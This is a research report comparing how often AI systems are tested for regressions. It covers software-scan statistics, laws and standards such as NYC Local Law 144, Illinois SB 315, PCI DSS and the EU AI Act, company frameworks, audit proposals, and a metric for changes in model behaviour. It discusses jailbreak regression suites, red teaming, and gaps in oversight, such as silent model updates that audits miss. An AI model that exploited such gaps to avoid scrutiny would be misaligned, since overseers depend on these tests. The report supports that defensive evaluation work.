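Companies have long scanned conventional software for security flaws, so their records might show whether frequent testing helps. Veracode's *State of Software Security* (2020) analysed more than a million scans of about 132,000 applications. Teams that scanned an application 1 to 12 times a year took 217 days to close half of its known flaws. This took 124 days at 13 to 52 scans a year, 77 days at 53 to 260, and 62 days at more than 260.

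Veracode sells these scans, so it benefits from the finding. The comparison may also be confounded, since a team that cares about security may both scan more often and fix flaws faster. Veracode's statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as the application's size and age, shows a smaller difference. Scanning one standard deviation more often was associated with closing half of the flaws 22.5 days sooner. The model can't adjust for how much a team cares about security or how many engineers it has.

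A more basic problem is that Veracode counted from the discovery of a flaw, while exposure time in this comparison ends at discovery. The figures therefore leave out the time before discovery, which frequent scanning should shorten most directly. They also exaggerate the difference in repair times, because Veracode learned of a repair only at the next scan. A team that scanned every two months could not record a repair in less than two months, even if it fixed the flaw the same day.

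A British programme has the same limitation. According to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published in February 2026, a new service continuously scans the systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness. The median fix time fell from 50 days to 8 for problems with internet domain records, and from 53 days to 32 for other weaknesses.

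The times behind the first figure run from the alert to the repair, according to the press release's notes, although the release itself presents the figure as a reduction in how long a weakness could go unnoticed. The service also gave each organisation specific advice and followed up until the problem was fixed, which may have helped more than continuous scanning did. There was no comparison group, and the government was promoting its own programme.

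Both sources mainly cover automated scans, which correspond to frequent narrow tests. Neither compares organisations by how often they hire experts to try to break into their systems (penetration testing). That comparison would be closer to the choice between annual and more frequent comprehensive assessments.

### Has anyone compared the two approaches directly?

No published study appears to have given the two approaches equal budgets on a language-model system and counted the regressions each one caught. Even so, advice to test continuously is common. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, recommends continuous red teaming rather than a single exercise, along with a regression suite that includes known jailbreaks. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't establish how a deployer should divide its budget between comprehensive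 assessments and narrow tests.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang and Esposito, who repeatedly evaluated one deployed agent over several months. The agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations, adjusted for differences between reviewers. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But the company evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no period or group without evaluation for comparison, and Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the testing caused the improvement. They also didn't compare their roughly fortnightly batches with a single larger assessment.

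Repeated tests can mislead when the reviewers change. In this data, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement over the period. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the unadjusted scores levelled off even though the agent was still improving. A company that spends its budget on frequent human ratings therefore needs reviewers to score some of the same batches, so that it can tell a change of reviewer from a change in the agent.

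In one case, a small daily test may have detected a change to a model about two days before the developer announced it. *GardenBench* (2026), an inexpensive capability test, recorded a fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July 2026, during a trial that ran from 20 to 28 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. But the fall may have been due to chance, because it was slight, the trial lasted only nine days, and other models' scores also fluctuated from day to day.

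## What testing frequencies do laws, standards and audit proposals set, and on what evidence?

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies have chosen testing frequencies without a direct comparison of one-time comprehensive assessments and frequent narrow tests. Some of their rules set a date for the next test, some require one after a specified change, and some do both. Several rules concern fairness or a company's internal procedures, so a company can comply with those without testing whether an update has weakened its security.

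### Audits once a year

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless the tool was audited for bias "no more than one year prior to the use of such tool" (text published by American Legal Publishing). Employers must also publish a summary of the results and the distribution date of the audited tool.

This part of the law does not shorten the one-year limit when the tool changes. An employer could commission an audit in January, move to a new model in February and rely on the January results until the following January, unless the city decided that the new model made the system a different tool. The city consulted the public twice on the detailed rules, but the statement of purpose in NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) repeats the one-year limit without giving a reason.

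Facchini argues that the limit relies on the tool behaving much the same for a year, although the provider can change or replace the model at any time. If that happens, the audit report won't show that its results no longer apply. Employers who run an open model on their own servers face less of this risk, because they decide when the model changes.

Illinois also requires a yearly audit, but of a very different kind. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) became law on 7 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor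 checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

That description does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its latest model were easier to jailbreak than the previous one, provided it had assessed and reported the risks as the Act requires.

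The Act also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) notes that California and New York have very similar laws without the annual audit.

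### Fixed dates, with extra tests after changes

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, comes closest to combining broad assessments with narrow tests. Organisations that handle card data must commission a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to their infrastructure or applications. They must also scan for known weaknesses at least every three months and after significant changes.

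The standard would apply to the bank's assistant if it handled card numbers, but it was written for conventional software. A vulnerability scan checks for problems such as an unpatched server and would not detect that the assistant had started to disclose balances. It is also debatable whether a new model version counts as a significant change when the bank's own software stays the same.

Many leading developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. For their most powerful models, signatories agree to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger can be a length of time, an amount of computing, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with which tools. If the results are concerning, the company carries out a deeper assessment.

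Signatories also update their report on a model when a change seriously undermines their earlier argument that the model's risks are acceptable. They update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. Under the Code, companies therefore use quick tests to decide when more demanding ones are worthwhile. The Code's weakness is that two companies can choose very different trigger points and both comply.

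### New assessments only after a change

Under the EU AI Act, companies will have to assess high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before putting them on the market and again after any "substantial modification". This means a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The Act sets no regular schedule for reassessment, but certificates from outside bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

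This definition is partly circular, because a company often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system. It also gives companies an incentive to describe future changes in the original assessment. A company might list a move to a newer model among its plans, even though nobody can say in advance how that model will behave. If the provider of the underlying model changes it without telling the company, the company won't know there is anything to assess.

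### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of themselves

OpenAI ties most of its assessments to new models and new capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these rules may soon change.

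OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

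OpenAI has one annual deadline, for reviewing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the EU AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least every 12 months and requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. The annual review covers only the document and doesn't oblige anyone to retest a model.

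None of these rules clearly covers a one-line change to a system prompt, yet changes that looked minor caused most of the regressions that companies have publicly described. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad test suite on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but only to check coding quality.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 both companies promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator working inside a company could in principle watch each change as it happens, whereas an annual auditor sees the company for a few weeks.

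On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

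The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have a narrow scope and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

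Even with full access, these evaluators might catch few regressions in deployed products. Their first assessments focus on models being trained or used inside OpenAI, so they could miss later changes to a product's prompt or filters.

### Proposals to match the frequency to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each part of a company's safety claims as often as that part is likely to change. Governance, safety culture and release procedures change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident could trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would continuously check whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model's API. The paper also proposes basing the frequency on how much risk a change could create.

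They would also let certificates expire early. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covered, and which changes would put it in doubt. After such a change, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed the system. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must seek an amended certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. If the bank's assistant had such a certificate, a move to a new model would put it under review even if the last audit was only a month old.

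*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares four options for how often a company's internal auditors should examine its safety controls.

| Frequency | Where they would use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Governance and stable technical controls | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Every three or six months | The highest-risk areas, and after serious incidents | A heavy workload, and uncommon in other industries |
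| When a need arises | Sudden risks outside the audit plan, with results in six to eight weeks | Limited assurance |
| Continuously | Alongside periodic audits | High initial cost and a need for specialist skills |

Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and models both keep changing, but model audits cost the most and delay releases the most. Findings about governance stay current longest and are the cheapest to obtain. A company that chose its audits by price would therefore keep repeating governance audits, even though they need repeating least.

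Gomez and colleagues doubt that annual audits are enough, partly because AI develops so quickly. They cite estimates that the computing power used in training doubles about every six months and that a major model appears about every 110 days. These figures measure how fast new and more capable models arrive. A tester choosing an interval also needs to know how often a new model loses a safety behaviour, which Gomez and colleagues don't estimate.

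*AI Assurance* (2026) goes further and calls continuous regression tests of individual prompts the only reliable defence against drift. In its example, a provider quietly updates a model, and a travel assistant built on it begins to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first. Weeks pass before anyone identifies the pattern. "Only" is too strong, because the cheap probes described earlier could detect many silent updates and trigger the same tests when needed.

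### What counts as a material change?

Any rule that requires a new assessment when a system changes depends on someone deciding which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on which changes should require a new certificate.

AI companies have tended to define the threshold for retesting by capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since rewritten, called for a new comprehensive assessment after a model made gains equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

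In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal to require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

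Capability thresholds can help a company decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they are a poor guide to regressions, because a model can lose a safety behaviour without becoming more capable. If a bank rewrites its assistant's system prompt and the assistant starts to disclose balances, the underlying model's perplexity does not change.

Testers can instead measure how much the system's behaviour has changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends running a stored set and a fresh set of requests after every update and calculating

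D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives it, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. In the earlier bank example, an update fixed 25 of 200 adversarial prompts and broke 10. If every safe response was a refusal, D is 35/200, or 17.5%. A tester could find all ten regressions by reading those 35 responses instead of all 200.

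D counts improvements and regressions alike, so *RADE* treats a change as a reason to look at the responses, not as a failure. D also misses cases where the content gets worse but the kind of outcome stays the same. For example, both versions of the assistant might answer a question about joint accounts, but only the new one might include another customer's balance. Testers therefore still need to grade the content of the answers, as *RADE* recommends.

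A team can also avoid the AI Act's circular definition by measuring behaviour. It can run a narrow test after every known change and use the results to decide whether the change is material enough for a broad assessment. The team still has to choose a threshold for each requirement.

### Cost and over-reaction

Frequent audits leave the people who build and protect a system less time for safety work. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up, and Gomez and colleagues warn that too many audits can cause "assurance fatigue".

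*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) recommends spending more on auditing the systems that could do the most harm. Gomez and colleagues write that many leading developers already have outside evaluators test their models before release, so further audits of the models would cost less than starting from nothing.

Automation also lowers the cost of testing, but it can change what a company tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of the company's preparedness work, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". This may be true for tests that the company has already written, but it is less reassuring about unknown weaknesses, which experts need time to find.

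If every release suspended a certificate, a team with 260 releases a year would hardly ever hold a valid one, and it might delay a security fix to avoid another audit. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reacting to changes and suggest that each certificate define a material change in advance. Under their proposal, companies would tell auditors about planned changes. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because monitoring for changes can also reveal accidental losses of quality.

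### How the intervals compare with the evidence

No study supports a single testing interval, in months, for every system. Fan and colleagues recommend retesting after each materially new release, and say that a universal interval is outside the scope of their evidence. They compared whole generations of models, so their results also can't show how small an update must be for a team to safely skip the test.

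The same study offers some support for certificates that expire when the model changes. Fan and colleagues set a pass mark at the median score for each benchmark and counted how often a model line crossed it between generations. This happened in four to six of the eight steps, depending on the benchmark, so one generation's result was little help in predicting whether the next would pass. However, eight steps are very few, a pass mark at the median makes crossings more likely, and the benchmarks involved no attackers.

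Zhang and Esposito come closest to deriving an interval from data. Their five-week estimate for the interviewing agent has a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, which includes quarterly testing but not six-monthly or annual testing. The estimate concerns one agent's interview quality, so it is weak evidence for how often a bank should test its assistant's security.

The public incidents are also evidence against long intervals between tests. A quarterly test on a fixed date would have had about a one in six chance of running during the 15 days when Claude Code was losing its earlier reasoning, and an annual test about a one in 24 chance.

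The case for testing after changes is stronger than for testing at any fixed interval, but testers can do this only when they know about the changes. Facchini therefore recommends that regulators require providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every API response. Without such a rule, tests on fixed dates are still useful for catching regressions from unannounced changes.

| Rule or proposal | Interval | Change that triggers action | What it examines | Main gap for security regressions |
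|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | One year | None | Bias in hiring tools | Doesn't test security, and the model can change the day after the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | One year, from 2028 | A new or substantially modified model requires a report | Compliance and internal controls | The auditor may not test the model |
| PCI DSS | 12 months for penetration tests, three for scans | A significant change | Systems that handle card data | A model update may not count as significant |
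| EU Code of Practice | Six months for reports on the most capable models | Trigger points set by the company, and material changes | Large-scale risks from powerful models | Companies choose their own trigger points |
| EU AI Act | None, apart from the expiry of certificates | A substantial modification | High-risk systems | Companies may not know about silent changes |
| OpenAI's policies | 12 months, for a review of one framework | A new stage or capability level | Models and their safeguards | Small changes after release |
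| Brundage and colleagues | 6 to 12 months for slow-moving parts, continuous for the fastest | Training runs, releases and incidents | Developers' safety and security claims | No agreed definition of a material change |
| Gomez and colleagues | From yearly to continuous, depending on the risk | Incidents and unexpected gains in capability | Models, technical controls and governance | Audits of the model cost the most |
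| Facchini | None | A change of model | Bias, across a whole class of models | Depends on providers announcing changes |
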